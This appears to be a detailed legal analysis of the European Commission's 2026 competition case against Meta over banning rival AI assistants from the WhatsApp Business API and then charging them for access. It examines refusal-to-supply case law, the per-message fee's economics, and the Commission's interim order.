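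The Commission is considering whether to designate some AI services as "virtual assistants", an existing category under the Digital Markets Act. If it designated Meta AI, Meta would take on duties as the owner of an assistant, but those duties would not necessarily give other assistants a right to use WhatsApp.

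## When does EU law forbid a dominant company to close its platform to rivals?

Even a dominant company may normally choose whom it deals with, because Article 102 contains no general duty to share what a company has built. In 1998 Francis Jacobs, an advocate general (an adviser who gives the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it rules), wrote that the EU's member states generally recognise this freedom, some of them in their constitutions, and that incursions on it "require careful justification". The case note *Oscar Bronner v Mediaprint (Judgment)* quotes the passage but wrongly attributes it to the Court.

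The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made exceptions, ruling against a company that refused to sell a raw material to a competitor and against broadcasters that withheld their weekly schedules from the publisher of a general television guide. Three later judgments, *Bronner*, *Slovak Telekom* and *Android Auto*, set different tests for such cases. Meta's ban was probably lawful under the *Bronner* test but probably unlawful under the *Android Auto* test.

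### Bronner: newspaper delivery in Austria

The strictest test comes from the European Court of Justice's 1998 judgment in *Oscar Bronner*. Mediaprint published two Austrian dailies that together had 46.8% of the country's newspaper circulation, and it ran the only nationwide service that delivered papers to subscribers' homes early in the morning. Oscar Bronner's company published *Der Standard*, a daily with 3.6% of circulation, and wanted to pay Mediaprint to deliver it. The post usually came only in the late morning, and *Der Standard* had too few subscribers to support its own delivery service.

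Mediaprint replied that it had invested heavily in the service, that it lacked the capacity to deliver for every Austrian publisher, and that dominance did not oblige it to subsidise its competitors. Meta has made the same argument about subsidy in the WhatsApp case.

The Court held that Mediaprint's refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access and had no objective justification. The service also had to be indispensable to that company's business, with no actual or potential substitute.

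Bronner lost because access to Mediaprint's delivery service was not indispensable. Publishers could also sell papers by post, in shops and at kiosks, and the Court accepted these as alternatives even though they might be less advantageous. Nothing prevented other publishers from setting up a second delivery service, alone or together. Bronner could not rely on *Der Standard*'s small size. It would have had to show at least that a second service was not viable even for newspapers with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's.

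AI assistants can reach users through app stores and websites, much as newspapers can reach readers through the post and kiosks. ChatGPT reaches nearly all its users that way. Luzia also has its own app. It lost more than half of its monthly users when its maker tried to move them there, but the Court did not require the alternatives to be equally good.

The Commission would have a stronger argument that a competitor could not build a second WhatsApp. People open WhatsApp because their friends and relatives use it, and a company cannot hire those users the way a publisher can hire people to deliver newspapers. But this matters only if an assistant needs a messaging app. Poke has the strongest claim to need one because its maker designed it to work inside messaging apps, but even Poke could use apps other than WhatsApp. On the public evidence, the Commission would probably lose under *Bronner*.

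### Slovak Telekom: access on bad terms

In March 2021, the Court limited *Bronner* in *Slovak Telekom* (C-165/19 P). Slovak Telekom owned the copper lines that connected most Slovak homes to the telephone network, and telecoms rules required it to let other broadband providers use them. In 2014 the Commission fined the company for undermining that access for years by withholding information the other providers needed, imposing unfair conditions and setting prices that left them too little margin to compete.

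Slovak Telekom argued that the Commission should have proved that the company's lines were indispensable, but the Court disagreed and dismissed the appeal. *Bronner* protects a company from being forced to deal with someone, but Slovak Telekom was already dealing with its competitors, as the rules required. Ordering a company to offer fairer terms interferes less with its freedom than ordering it to open its property. Schrepel lists *TeliaSonera* and *Google Shopping* as further cases in which the Court did not apply *Bronner* because the company had granted access on unfair terms.

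*Slovak Telekom* does little to help the Commission challenge the original ban, because in October 2025 Meta shut AI assistants out rather than offering them bad terms, and no telecoms rule obliged it to admit them. The judgment is more relevant to the fee that Meta introduced in March 2026, although the Commission treats that fee as equivalent to a refusal.

Oddly, under *Bronner* and *Slovak Telekom*, abuse is easier to prove against a dominant company that gives rivals access on harsh terms than against one that excludes them completely. If these were the only two precedents, a total ban would have been legally safer for Meta than harsh terms.

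### Android Auto: platforms built for others

The Commission relies instead on *Android Auto* (C-233/23), which the Court decided in February 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the energy company Enel launched JuicePass in 2018, an Italian app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which displays smartphone apps on a car's screen.

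Google refused. It first said that only media and messaging apps were compatible without a specific template (a ready-made design that developers adapt). It later cited security and the resources needed to create a new template. Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million. Google challenged the fine, and Italy's Council of State asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 102.

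Castillo de la Torre (2025), who heads the competition team in the Commission's Legal Service, writes in the presentation *Android Auto (C-233/23)* that the Italian authority had tried to satisfy *Bronner* by arguing that drivers had no other safe and convenient way to use the app. The Court decided that this was unnecessary. *Bronner*, which requires access to be indispensable, applies to infrastructure that a dominant company owns and developed for its own business. If the company developed it "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use that infrastructure", access does not have to be indispensable. It can be enough that the platform makes an app more attractive to consumers.

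The authority must still show that the refusal can exclude a competing product, or obstruct or delay its development, and that the refusal is not competition on the merits. The Court left it to the Italian judges to apply this test to Google.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changed. The law firm Luther's *ECJ facilitates enforcement of claims of app providers against dominant platforms* (2025) describes it as a departure from *Bronner*. Castillo de la Torre, who works for the Commission but was giving personal views, says *Bronner* was always the exception and cites earlier cases about ice-cream freezers and Lithuanian railways in which it did not apply. The disagreement affects platforms that fit neither description neatly, because they fall under the easier test if *Bronner* is the exception.

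The limits of *Bronner* are still unsettled. Schrepel points to *BEH*, a pending case about a Bulgarian gas company. In April 2026, an advocate general advised the Court in that case that *Bronner* could still apply to a publicly financed pipeline.

### For whom did Meta build the API?

The WhatsApp Business API seems to fit *Android Auto* well, because its whole purpose is to connect other companies' systems to WhatsApp. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* says that *Android Auto* would prohibit the ban because Meta "clearly" built the API for third parties.

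Meta responds, as it did to the Italian authority, that general-purpose chatbots never fitted the API's purpose. On this view, Meta opened the API so that businesses could talk to their customers, and companies like OpenAI used it for something else.

Google made a similar argument. Android Auto was open to media and messaging apps but not to charging apps, and the Court still treated it as a platform for third parties. The lack of a template for charging apps mattered only when the Court considered whether Google had a justification. If judges treat WhatsApp the same way, the API's intended use will not make the indispensability condition apply.

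Meta could try to distinguish customers from competitors. A travel agency that sends booking details makes WhatsApp more useful, whereas ChatGPT competes with Meta AI. A company that opens its platform to customers has not obviously agreed to host competitors. But the Italian authority suspected that Google was also protecting its own product, since it had developed, or could develop, an app with features like JuicePass's.

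Timing may give Meta a better argument. Castillo de la Torre suggests that the test depends on the company's purpose when it decided to develop the platform. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could argue that it never had general-purpose assistants in mind. However, the Court referred to use by third parties in general and did not require the owner to foresee every kind of user. Meta also later promoted the API to AI developers, and its terms did not exclude assistants until October 2025.

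Judges could also see WhatsApp itself, rather than the API, as the relevant infrastructure. That would bring the case closer to *Bronner*, because Meta runs WhatsApp mainly as its own service for consumers. The Commission's choice of the API is more natural, because the assistants used the API and Meta closed it to them.

### Does it matter that Meta had already let rivals in?

Luzia, ChatGPT and Copilot were already on WhatsApp when Meta announced the ban, whereas JuicePass had never worked with Android Auto. Several lawyers think this weakens Meta's position. *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues, 2025) says that a dominant company probably breaks the law if it opens an asset and later hinders particular third parties from using it. Steptoe also thinks the Commission can prove an abuse more easily when a company withdraws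 access it granted voluntarily.

In the WhatsApp decision, the Commission used rivals' earlier access to help determine which legal test applies. Older cases did not go quite so far. Schrepel compared 73 EU cases about access to something that a dominant company controls. When a company had cut off an existing customer, the Commission and the courts took this into account but still applied the law on refusals to supply. In a case about spare parts for watches, the Commission held that earlier supply was not enough on its own.

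*Bronner* shows that earlier access does not settle the matter on its own. Mediaprint was already delivering another publisher's newspaper, *Wirtschaftsblatt*, as part of a larger deal that included printing and kiosk sales, yet the Court applied the strict test. Letting in one outsider on those terms evidently did not turn a private delivery service into a platform for third parties.

Meta let in far more than one outsider, since roughly 600,000 business accounts in the EU use the API. In June, in remarks that the European Commission published, Ribera said that WhatsApp had let in AI assistants as it had other businesses, such as travel agents.

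The earlier access is therefore most useful to the Commission as evidence. It suggests that Meta meant others to use the API, and that assistants could run on it without destroying Meta's business. But the claim should not depend on whether a particular company already had access. Under *Android Auto*, a startup that wanted to launch an assistant on WhatsApp in November 2025 is in much the same position as Luzia, even though the startup had no existing access to lose.

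### What harm must the Commission show?

An open platform's refusal to admit a rival is not automatically illegal. Under *Android Auto*, the Commission needs tangible evidence that the ban was capable of harming competition, but it does not have to prove that the ban drove any assistant out of the market. The company gets the benefit of the doubt. The law firm Ashurst stresses in *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* that authorities must consider all the relevant facts.

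A dominant company can break EU law by closing its platform even if the excluded rivals keep growing. Suppose an assistant has one million users when it loses access to WhatsApp and 1.2 million a year later. If it would otherwise have reached 1.5 million, the ban has held it back. In *Android Auto* the Court explained that rivals may grow because they find ways around the harm, and that they might have grown more without it.

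This matters because the market for AI assistants is growing quickly, and ChatGPT would probably have kept growing even without WhatsApp. The Commission can focus on smaller companies and on users whom assistants would not otherwise reach. If OpenAI's evidence to the Italian authority is right, most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp were such users, though they were a small share of all ChatGPT users.

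Meta could respond that being built into WhatsApp has not made Meta AI especially popular, judging by its low use in Italy. This is a fair point about the value of WhatsApp's reach, but the Italian figures come from before the ban took full effect, when people could still choose ChatGPT within WhatsApp.

The Commission also has some freedom in defining the market. The Court held in *Android Auto* that, when a market is new or changing quickly, an authority can identify the market without defining its exact limits and show how the conduct could harm actual or potential competition there. The Commission therefore does not have to decide whether Poke, which does tasks inside a chat, competes in the same market as Copilot.

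### Do assistants need WhatsApp?

Meta's main public defence is that rival chatbots do not need WhatsApp, because people can find them elsewhere. Techzine's *EU Commission targets Meta’s blockade of rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp* quotes a spokesperson as denying that the API is an "essential" channel for chatbots, while SiliconANGLE quotes the word as "key". The difference matters legally because a channel can be very useful without being essential, and under *Android Auto* that could be enough for EU law to forbid closing it.

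Meta is right about how most people reach assistants, and under *Bronner* this defence would probably win the case. Under *Android Auto* it only helps Meta argue that the harm is small. If nearly everyone who would have used Luzia on WhatsApp installed its app instead, the ban could hardly delay Luzia's growth, but evidence from Luzia's maker suggests that many would not install it.

The Commission rejected this defence in its June decision on the legal ground, quoted by Schrepel, that "access does not need to be indispensable". According to Schrepel, who analysed 676 Commission decisions, only the June decision cites *Android Auto*. No earlier Commission decision therefore shows how far that judgment extends.

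Steptoe's lawyers nevertheless expect the final decision in the main case to depend on whether access is "genuinely indispensable for competing assistants, rather than just attractive input", and on whether withdrawing it eliminates effective competition. The Wolters Kluwer post, by contrast, treats *Android Auto* as sufficient and concludes that Meta's new terms probably break competition law in themselves.

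Steptoe wrote before the full decision was public. It says that withdrawing access makes an abuse easier to prove, but does not explain why the strict condition of indispensability should then return in the final decision. It may expect the lower threshold to apply only at the interim stage, but that stage lowers the standard of proof, not the legal conditions for an abuse. If the API is a platform for third parties, the Commission does not have to show indispensability in the final decision, just as it did not have to in June.

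The Wolters Kluwer author therefore interprets *Android Auto* better, but goes too far in treating the infringement as nearly established. The Commission still has to prove dominance and a capacity to harm competition, and to answer any justification Meta offers. Steptoe's prediction could also come true if the EU courts decide that Meta built the API for a narrower purpose. The Commission would be prudent to gather evidence of how much each assistant depends on WhatsApp, which would help it under either test.

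### Could technical strain justify the ban?

An objective justification can make a refusal lawful even if it harms competitors. In *Android Auto* the Court accepted that a refusal is justified if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. If neither applied, Google had to develop the missing template within a reasonable time. It could ask for a fair payment that reflected the cost of the work and allowed it an appropriate benefit.

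Meta can't easily argue that giving rivals access is impossible, because Luzia had operated on WhatsApp for two and a half years. Meta also didn't have to build anything like a new template. Its argument that chatbots cause disruption fits better as a claim about protecting the platform's integrity. If large volumes of chatbot messages delayed airlines' boarding passes, for instance, Meta would have a legitimate reason to act.

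Meta would also need to show that a ban was necessary. It could perhaps have limited the number of messages each assistant sent, charged for heavy use, or admitted new providers gradually while it added capacity. OpenAI says it offered Meta resources and Meta turned them down for strategic reasons. If Meta's documents confirm this, the technical defence will be much harder to believe.

Meta's later conduct also weakens the argument. It readmitted assistants for a fee in March 2026, less than two months after the ban took full effect. A fee might reduce traffic, so this alone doesn't disprove the strain. But Schrepel reports that Meta then told the Commission it would restore free access for a month from 13 May while the two discussed commitments. Meta must have thought its systems could cope with free chatbots for at least that long.

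The Commission also rejected the technical defence in the June decision, according to MLex. This seems right on the public evidence, though Meta could still produce detailed traffic data in the main case. If those data showed a real capacity problem, it might justify some limits on assistants, but it would be less likely to justify excluding all of Meta's rivals while Meta AI remained.

### Does forced sharing discourage investment?

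*Bronner* is strict partly because a duty to share can make companies less willing to invest. If Mediaprint had known it would have to deliver its competitors' newspapers, it might not have set up its delivery service. Its competitors would also have had less reason to create their own.

The concern also applies to digital platforms. Suppose a company could spend €10 million on an interface and earn €12 million from the businesses that use it. It would go ahead, expecting a profit of €2 million. Now suppose there is a 25% chance that the law will force it to admit a rival for free, which would cost it €10 million in another market. The expected loss is €2.5 million, more than the profit, so the company keeps its platform closed to everyone, including the rival.

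In *Android Auto*, the Court decided that concern about a platform owner's incentives does not justify the strict test when the owner built the platform for third parties and accepted the cost of doing so. The Commission applied the same reasoning to WhatsApp. Schrepel quotes the Commission's finding that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access". In the Commission's view, a dominant company that has voluntarily opened such a platform cannot later argue that access harms its incentives.

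This is a good answer for the API, which already exists, but it is less convincing for the next platform, whose owner can learn from Meta's experience and never open it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access and the DMA’s Centralised Enforcement* notes that a rule against closing a platform once it is open may give dominant companies more freedom if they keep their platforms closed from the start. Such a rule could also discourage experiments, because a company willing to host AI assistants for a trial year may refuse if it thinks it can never remove them.

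The effect may be limited for two reasons. First, opening a platform is often profitable in itself. Meta wants businesses on WhatsApp because they pay to send messages, and it would lose that income if it closed the API to everyone. Second, the law allows the owner to charge a fair price for access. In the example, if the rival paid €4 million, the expected loss would fall to €1.5 million and the company would build the interface after all. The strength of this second reason depends on what fee the Commission would accept.

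Castillo de la Torre calls the most dramatic predictions about *Android Auto* "overblown" and points out that the case was about delaying a promising rival while Google developed its own product. Meta's ban fits that description, since it came seven months after Meta began rolling out Meta AI in Europe. A ban on businesses that Meta did not compete with would be a harder case.

### Tying and self-preferencing

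The Commission could have framed its case against Meta as one of tying, which means making customers who want one product take another with it. Tying, including that of the Google Search app and the Chrome browser, was central to its case against Google over Android phones, according to the CJEU's *Google LLC, Alphabet Inc v European Commission* (2026). The Court dismissed Google's appeal in July 2026 and confirmed a fine of about €4.1 billion, according to SCL's *CJEU upholds Google’s €4.1 billion fine in competition law case*.

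A tying case would be about Meta AI being built into WhatsApp, which is where Italy's competition authority began its investigation. The Commission would have to show that WhatsApp and Meta AI are separate products and that combining them can harm competition. It would not need to show that rivals had a right to use the API, and the case could succeed even if Meta had never banned any rivals. The remedy might be to let users remove the Meta AI icon or choose between assistants.

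Self-preferencing means treating one's own product better than competitors' products on the same platform. In *Google Shopping*, which the CJEU decided in 2024, Google had displayed its own shopping comparison service more prominently than others in its search results. Wolters Kluwer notes that this theory requires rival assistants to be available on WhatsApp. It therefore did not apply well to the ban, but it could become relevant once rivals return. Users would still find Meta AI in the search bar, whereas before the ban they had to look up a phone number for ChatGPT.

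## Why did the Commission reject paid access?

On 4 March 2026, two days after answering the February objections, Meta announced that rival AI assistants could return to WhatsApp in Europe if they paid for every service message they sent. The Commission concluded that rivals could not afford the fee, so Meta AI would in practice remain the only AI assistant on WhatsApp. But EU law does not generally entitle competitors to free access, and the Commission has not determined what Meta could lawfully charge.

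### The offer of 4 March

Meta had already introduced a fee in Italy, where the national authority had ordered it to let rivals stay. From 16 February, it charged rivals €0.0572 for each service message to an Italian user, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*. A Meta spokesperson said the company was "introducing pricing" where the law required it to admit AI chatbots.

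The March policy extended this to the rest of the EEA. Dataconomy reported that Meta would admit general-purpose assistants for 12 months and hoped to keep the Commission from intervening immediately. The fee was between €0.0490 and €0.1323 a message, depending on the recipient's country. Schrepel cites the same range from the Commission's decision. Meta began charging on 11 March, according to its price list.

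Twelve months is a short time for a company to adapt its product to WhatsApp and win users there. A startup that accepted the offer could not know whether Meta would let it stay after March 2027, or at what price.

Meta also kept the ban wherever the law did not force it to admit rivals. If it had seen the fee as an ordinary commercial price, it could have earned money by offering paid access worldwide. Its choice not to suggests it still preferred to have no rivals on WhatsApp, though it may also have wanted to avoid the extra support work it had complained about in October.

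### What providers would have paid

Suppose an assistant sends a user ten replies a day for 30 days. At the March rates, those 300 messages would cost the provider €14.70 in the cheapest country and €39.69 in the most expensive, not including the cost of running the language model. The table also shows a light user, who gets one reply a day, and a heavy user, who asks ten questions a day and gets each answer in three messages.

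| Use over 30 days | Messages | Lowest rate (€0.0490) | Italian rate (€0.0572) | Highest rate (€0.1323) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply a day | 30 | €1.47 | €1.72 | €3.97 |
| Ten replies a day | 300 | €14.70 | €17.16 | €39.69 |
| Ten questions a day, three messages each | 900 | €44.10 | €51.48 | €119.07 |

The heavy user's case follows an example on Meta's price list, in which the provider pays three charges when its assistant answers one prompt with three messages within five minutes. A single question could therefore cost the provider between 15 and 40 cents. Providers could save money by sending fewer, longer messages. That is easier for an assistant that drafts letters than for one like Poke, which does tasks inside the chat and may need to ask about a date, confirm a choice and report back.

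A standard subscription to a leading assistant costs about €20 a month. For a user who gets ten replies a day, Meta's fee would be almost three-quarters of that price in the cheapest country and twice that price in the most expensive. A provider could absorb the fee for subscribers who write only occasionally, but many people use assistants without paying.

A free assistant could try to cover Meta's fee with advertising. With one advert per reply, it would need to earn €49 per thousand adverts just to pay the lowest fee, and €132 to pay the highest. If advertisers paid €10 per thousand, each reply would bring in one cent, about a fifth of the lowest fee.

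Meta charged providers per message, so an assistant's heaviest users would have cost the most to serve. Suppose an assistant earns €5 a month from an average user and spends €3 of it on the model. The remaining €2 would pay for about 40 replies at Meta's lowest rate or 15 at its highest. To avoid a loss on users who needed more, the provider would have to limit replies, charge users or leave WhatsApp.

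Luzia grew quickly before November 2024, even though its maker also had to pay Meta then. Meta could cite this growth in response, but at the time it charged for each 24-hour conversation, so ten answers in one day cost no more than one.

### What Meta charged other businesses

When Meta introduced the fee, service messages were still free for other businesses. An airline's luggage bot could send 300 replies for free, while an AI Provider had to pay at least €14.70 to send the same number through the same interface. Meta's billing system put the assistants' messages in a separate category, "general_purpose_ai".

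There is a reasonable argument for charging AI assistants for replies that other businesses send for free. A shop that answers a customer's question may later pay Meta to deliver an order confirmation or a promotion, whereas an assistant sends almost nothing but replies. This would justify charging assistants something, but it does not explain why the fee was so high.

Meta later charged less for a typical reply from its own AI service than for delivering one from a rival assistant in Europe. In July 2026 it launched Business Agent, which answers customers on a company's behalf, and on 1 August it began charging $2 per million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes (Meta, 2026). A typical reply uses 20,000–25,000 tokens, so it costs 4–5 US cents, including both AI processing and delivery. The lowest European rate for rival assistants was about 6 US cents for delivery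 alone, at the exchange rate implied by Meta's Italian fee.

Rivals also had to pay for their models. In an example for Brazil, Meta estimates that a business using another company's AI pays about 2 cents a message for a simpler model and 9 cents for a more complex one. If a general-purpose assistant had similar costs, each reply would have cost its provider a total of 8 to 25 US cents under the March policy.

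These comparisons are imperfect because Meta stopped charging rivals in the EEA before it launched Business Agent, and a customer-service bot does a different job from ChatGPT. Still, in the same example, Meta gives 0.68 US cents as its ordinary price for delivering a message such as an order update to a Brazilian user. Unless Meta sells that service at a loss or has much higher costs in Europe, delivering a message costs it far less than 6 cents.

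### The supplementary statement of objections

The February objections did not cover the fee, so on 15 April the Commission sent Meta a supplementary statement of objections to give it a chance to respond. In it, the Commission took the preliminary view that the revised policy was "in effect equivalent to the previous access ban" and could stop competitors from entering or growing in the market for AI assistants.

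The Commission judged Meta's conduct by its effect more than its form. In a statement quoted by PPC Land (2026), Ribera said that "pricing that has a similar effect" to a ban did not change the Commission's view. This principle is sound, because otherwise a dominant company that broke the law by shutting out its rivals could escape by offering them access at a prohibitive price, such as €1,000 a message.

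It is harder to show that a fee of 5 to 13 cents has the same effect. In her June remarks, Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" and said that access remained blocked in practice for every assistant except Meta's. Chan noted that she did not elaborate. The rates support her claim for free assistants with active users, but less so for a subscription service whose users send a few messages a week.

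The fee could have kept out both OpenAI and Luzia's maker, for different reasons. OpenAI, as a large company, could afford to pay for longer than a startup, but so few of its users reached it through WhatsApp that it could refuse without endangering its business. Luzia's maker had a stronger reason to stay but probably less money to spend.

### Constructive refusal

A company makes a constructive refusal when it formally agrees to supply a competitor but sets unworkable terms. If Mediaprint, the Austrian publisher in *Bronner*, had agreed to deliver *Der Standard* but charged more than readers paid for the newspaper, Oscar Bronner's company would have been no better off than if Mediaprint had refused.

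Schrepel reports that, in the decision published in October 2026, the Commission called Meta's fee "equivalent to a refusal to provide access", despite Meta's argument that rivals had meaningful access again.

The Commission thus says that Meta closed an interface it had built for others, first through the ban and then through the fee. Using a single theory for both makes the case simpler and stops Meta from restarting the dispute every time it rewrites its terms.

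The disadvantage is that the case against the fee depends on the case against the ban. If the EU courts decide that *Bronner* applies to the API and that assistants can manage without the API, the ban was lawful. A fee that merely had the same effect would then be hard to condemn on this theory.

### Margin squeeze

The Commission could also have challenged the fee as a margin squeeze. A dominant company commits this abuse when it supplies its competitors but leaves too little difference between the price it charges them and the price it charges its own customers for an equally efficient competitor to make a profit.

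The leading case is *TeliaSonera* (C-52/09), which the Court of Justice decided in 2011. TeliaSonera owned Sweden's copper telephone network. It sold other companies access to its broadband connections and also sold broadband directly to households.

Suppose a network owner charges a competitor €20 a month for each connection and charges households €25 for broadband. If the competitor matches the household price, it has €5 left per customer. If billing, equipment and customer service cost it €8, it loses €3 a month on every customer, even if it is just as efficient as the network owner. The owner could cause the same problem by raising the connection price or lowering the household price.

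In *TeliaSonera* the Court held that an inadequate margin can be an abuse in itself, so an authority need not show that either the wholesale or the retail price is unlawful on its own. It also need not prove that the supply is indispensable, although indispensability makes harm more likely. An exclusionary effect is probable if competitors pay more for the supply than the dominant company charges its customers for the finished product.

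Meta's fee looks like an extreme example, because people use Meta AI on WhatsApp for free. A rival that also offered its assistant for free would pay Meta at least €0.0490 for each reply, so it would lose money even before it spent anything on a model.

One test of this is whether Meta AI could afford the fee. Between 500,000 and one million people used it daily on WhatsApp in Italy in November 2025. If each received five replies a day, Meta AI would owe between €143,000 and €286,000 a day at the Italian rate, or roughly €52–104 million a year. Meta might well decide that a free assistant was not worth that much in one country. But a charge from WhatsApp to Meta AI would only move money within Meta, whereas a rival has to pay the fee from its own funds.

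Meta may earn money from Meta AI indirectly, for example if it makes people use WhatsApp more or gives Meta data that improves its other products. Its rivals earn money from subscriptions and may use a free service to attract subscribers. To prove a margin squeeze, the Commission would therefore have to consider how much a user is worth to an assistant's provider, as well as the price users pay, and compare that value with the fee and the other costs of serving the user.

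Proving constructive refusal requires less of this accounting, so it suits an urgent provisional decision. In the main case, the Commission should still do the calculations, because a margin squeeze could give it a separate objection to the fee if the courts reject its argument that the API falls outside *Bronner*. Under *TeliaSonera*, a margin squeeze does not require indispensability. A margin squeeze claim would not help against the original ban, when Meta offered no price.

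### What would a fair payment be?

The best legal argument for charging comes from *Android Auto*, which allowed Google to ask Enel for a fair payment that included some benefit for itself. So even a company that must open its platform may earn something from doing so.

Meta's complaint that paying businesses subsidise companies like OpenAI makes some commercial sense. The API costs money to run, and a company whose assistant sends only free messages pays nothing towards that cost.

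In *Android Auto*, the Court was discussing payment for developing a new template, but Meta did not have to build anything comparable. Meta could still reasonably charge for servers, support and protection against spam. The judgment does not provide a formula for how much profit Meta could add.

Costs do not easily explain the size of the fee. The highest national rate was 2.7 times the lowest, although the messages travelled through the same system. Meta says it sets message prices by market and in line with industry standards. Companies that charge what customers will pay normally set prices this way, but this does not show that the fee was fair to competitors who had no other way to reach people on WhatsApp.

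Schrepel points out that the June decision leaves open what fee would be lawful. The fee could be based on the extra cost of serving AI assistants plus a modest profit, or it could match the price that other businesses pay for the same kind of message, which was zero in March and has been above zero since October. A matching price would be easier to check, because Meta publishes its ordinary prices and keeps its costs confidential. It could still be too high for free assistants, which send far more replies than a typical shop does.

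### The free month in May

On 12 May, less than four weeks after the supplementary objections, Meta agreed to suspend the fee for a month. *WhatsApp suspends AI chatbot fee; opens door on EU talks* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the Commission called the suspension equivalent to what it would have imposed through interim measures and was ready to discuss a voluntary settlement. Meta said the month would give the two sides time to reach "a quick and fair outcome" (*Meta seeks to avoid EU fine with free WhatsApp access*, The Star, 2026).

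The suspension took effect on 13 May. By then, Meta had been charging for service messages for nine weeks in most of the EEA and for just over 12 weeks in Italy.

Both sides had reasons to settle, because binding commitments would have let Meta avoid a finding of infringement and saved the Commission the work of proving one. Particle.news' *Meta Grants Rivals One-Month Free WhatsApp Business API Access* reports that the Commission wanted brief talks and expected Meta to show that it would fully address the competition concerns.

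A week later, two unnamed people told Reuters that Meta had offered rivals free access up to a certain number of messages, after which they would have to pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Offers AI Rivals in Europe Free WhatsApp Access* (2026). These accounts did not include the limit.

A free allowance would have helped small companies and partly answered Meta's complaint about giving OpenAI a free service. Its value would have depended on the limit and the price above it. If every provider could send 100,000 free messages a month, the allowance would cover only 333 users at 300 messages each. A startup with 10,000 such users would send three million messages and, at the lowest March rate, owe Meta about €142,000 a month after the allowance. It could launch for free but would have to pay the March fee long before it became a serious competitor to Meta AI.

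The Commission issued its order on 9 June, a few days before the free month was due to end. Neither Ribera's remarks that day nor the Commission's press release mentions the May talks, so the reasons they failed must partly be inferred. The leaked proposal still included a charge for successful rivals, whereas the Commission had insisted since April on the conditions that applied before October 2025, when assistants could send unlimited service messages for free.

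The free month also gave rivals little security. Meta had changed its policy three times in seven months and could have brought back the fee in mid-June without breaking any order from the Commission. A company deciding whether to relaunch its assistant on WhatsApp would have had to invest with only 31 days of free access promised. The June decision made the same free access a legal obligation.

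## How could the Commission order access before finishing its investigation?

EU law lets the Commission issue temporary orders in urgent competition cases, on less proof than it needs for a final decision. It used this power on 9 June 2026 to make Meta restore AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp for up to three years. Urgency is the most debatable part of the decision. The Commission has a good argument that small assistants could disappear during a long investigation, but there is less public evidence that Meta would come to dominate the whole market.

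### What Article 8 requires

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 (consolidated version, European Union, 2009) gives the Commission this power. The Commission must find an infringement at first sight, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of "serious and irreparable damage to competition". The Commission acts on its own initiative, so a company like Luzia's maker can ask for an order but has no right to one.

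The second condition is hard to meet. Damage is irreparable if a final decision could no longer undo it. Jones Day's *European Commission Revives "Interim Measures" in Antitrust Investigations* (2019) explains that financial loss alone does not normally qualify, since money can make up for it later. EU judges have been more willing to treat a loss as irreparable when it threatens a company's survival. Even then, the Commission must explain why the market would be worse off without the company, because Article 8 protects competition rather than individual competitors.

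The first condition is easier to meet than the standard for a final decision, which requires the Commission to prove every part of the infringement and gives the company the benefit of any doubt. In 1992, the EU courts annulled the Commission's refusal to issue an interim order requested by the French television channel La Cinq, because the Commission had demanded too much proof. They held that a finding at first sight does not require the certainty of a final decision.

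The Commission can leave more factual disputes unresolved in an interim order than in a final decision. One example is whether Meta developed the WhatsApp Business API for other companies. For an interim order, the Commission can rely on the roughly 600,000 EU business accounts that use the API and on Meta's invitations to AI developers. Before a final decision, it would also have to address any internal documents suggesting that Meta built the API for a narrower purpose.

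A final decision does not require urgency, so the Commission could lose the argument about irreparable damage and still win the main case.

### Camera Care, IMS Health and Broadcom

The Commission's power to order interim measures is older than Regulation 1/2003. In 1979 it received a complaint from Camera Care, a Belfast company that repaired, hired out and sold professional photographic equipment. Camera Care wanted supplies from the Swedish camera maker Hasselblad. The Commission thought it could not intervene before finishing its investigation, because the regulation then in force did not mention interim measures.

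In January 1980 the Court disagreed. It reasoned that the power to prohibit an infringement would be worth little if the damage was done before the Commission used it. But the Court allowed the Commission to act only in urgent cases, with temporary measures that went no further than the situation required.

At that time, serious and irreparable damage to the complainant could be enough. An EU paper for the OECD traces the two conditions in Article 8 to this case law, but when the EU's governments wrote the power into Regulation 1/2003, they referred only to damage to competition. Under the older test, the Commission could have relied directly on Luzia's losses.

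The Commission used the power several times over the next two decades. In 1983, for example, it ordered the chemicals group Akzo to stop undercutting a small British competitor. In July 2001 it ordered IMS Health, which sold data on medicine sales in Germany, to license its map of the country to competitors in return for royalties. The map divided Germany into 1,860 areas, and drug companies had become so used to it that competitors struggled to sell data arranged in any other way.

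According to Steptoe, the court suspended the order a few months later because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and did not consider the harm irreparable. The Commission withdrew the order in 2003.

*IMS Health* is the closest precedent to the WhatsApp case. In both, the Commission ordered a dominant company to share something with its competitors, relying on a legal theory it had rarely or never used in its earlier decisions. It is harder to convince a judge that conduct is illegal at first sight when the law itself is in dispute. The Commission has a firmer basis this time because the Court of Justice had decided *Android Auto* 16 months before the order. Meta had also already given its rivals access, whereas IMS had not licensed its map to the competitors who wanted it.

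After 2001 the Commission issued no interim orders in antitrust cases until 2019, when it issued one against Broadcom, an American chip maker that gave advantages to manufacturers of television boxes and modems if they bought exclusively or almost exclusively from it. Lecture slides from the College of Europe date the decision to 16 October 2019, and Ribera also gave 2019 as the year the Commission last used the power. The Commission's press release on the WhatsApp order mistakenly dates the Broadcom decision to 2009.

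The Commission ordered Broadcom to stop applying the terms in its contracts with six customers. According to Steptoe, the decision made clear that the Commission could act against gradual harm as well as immediate threats. This helps the Commission in the WhatsApp case, because an assistant that loses access to new users may decline over months or years.

Broadcom appealed but dropped the case after the Commission accepted its commitments in October 2020. The EU courts have therefore never ruled on whether an order under Article 8 was lawful, and Meta's case could be the first where they do.

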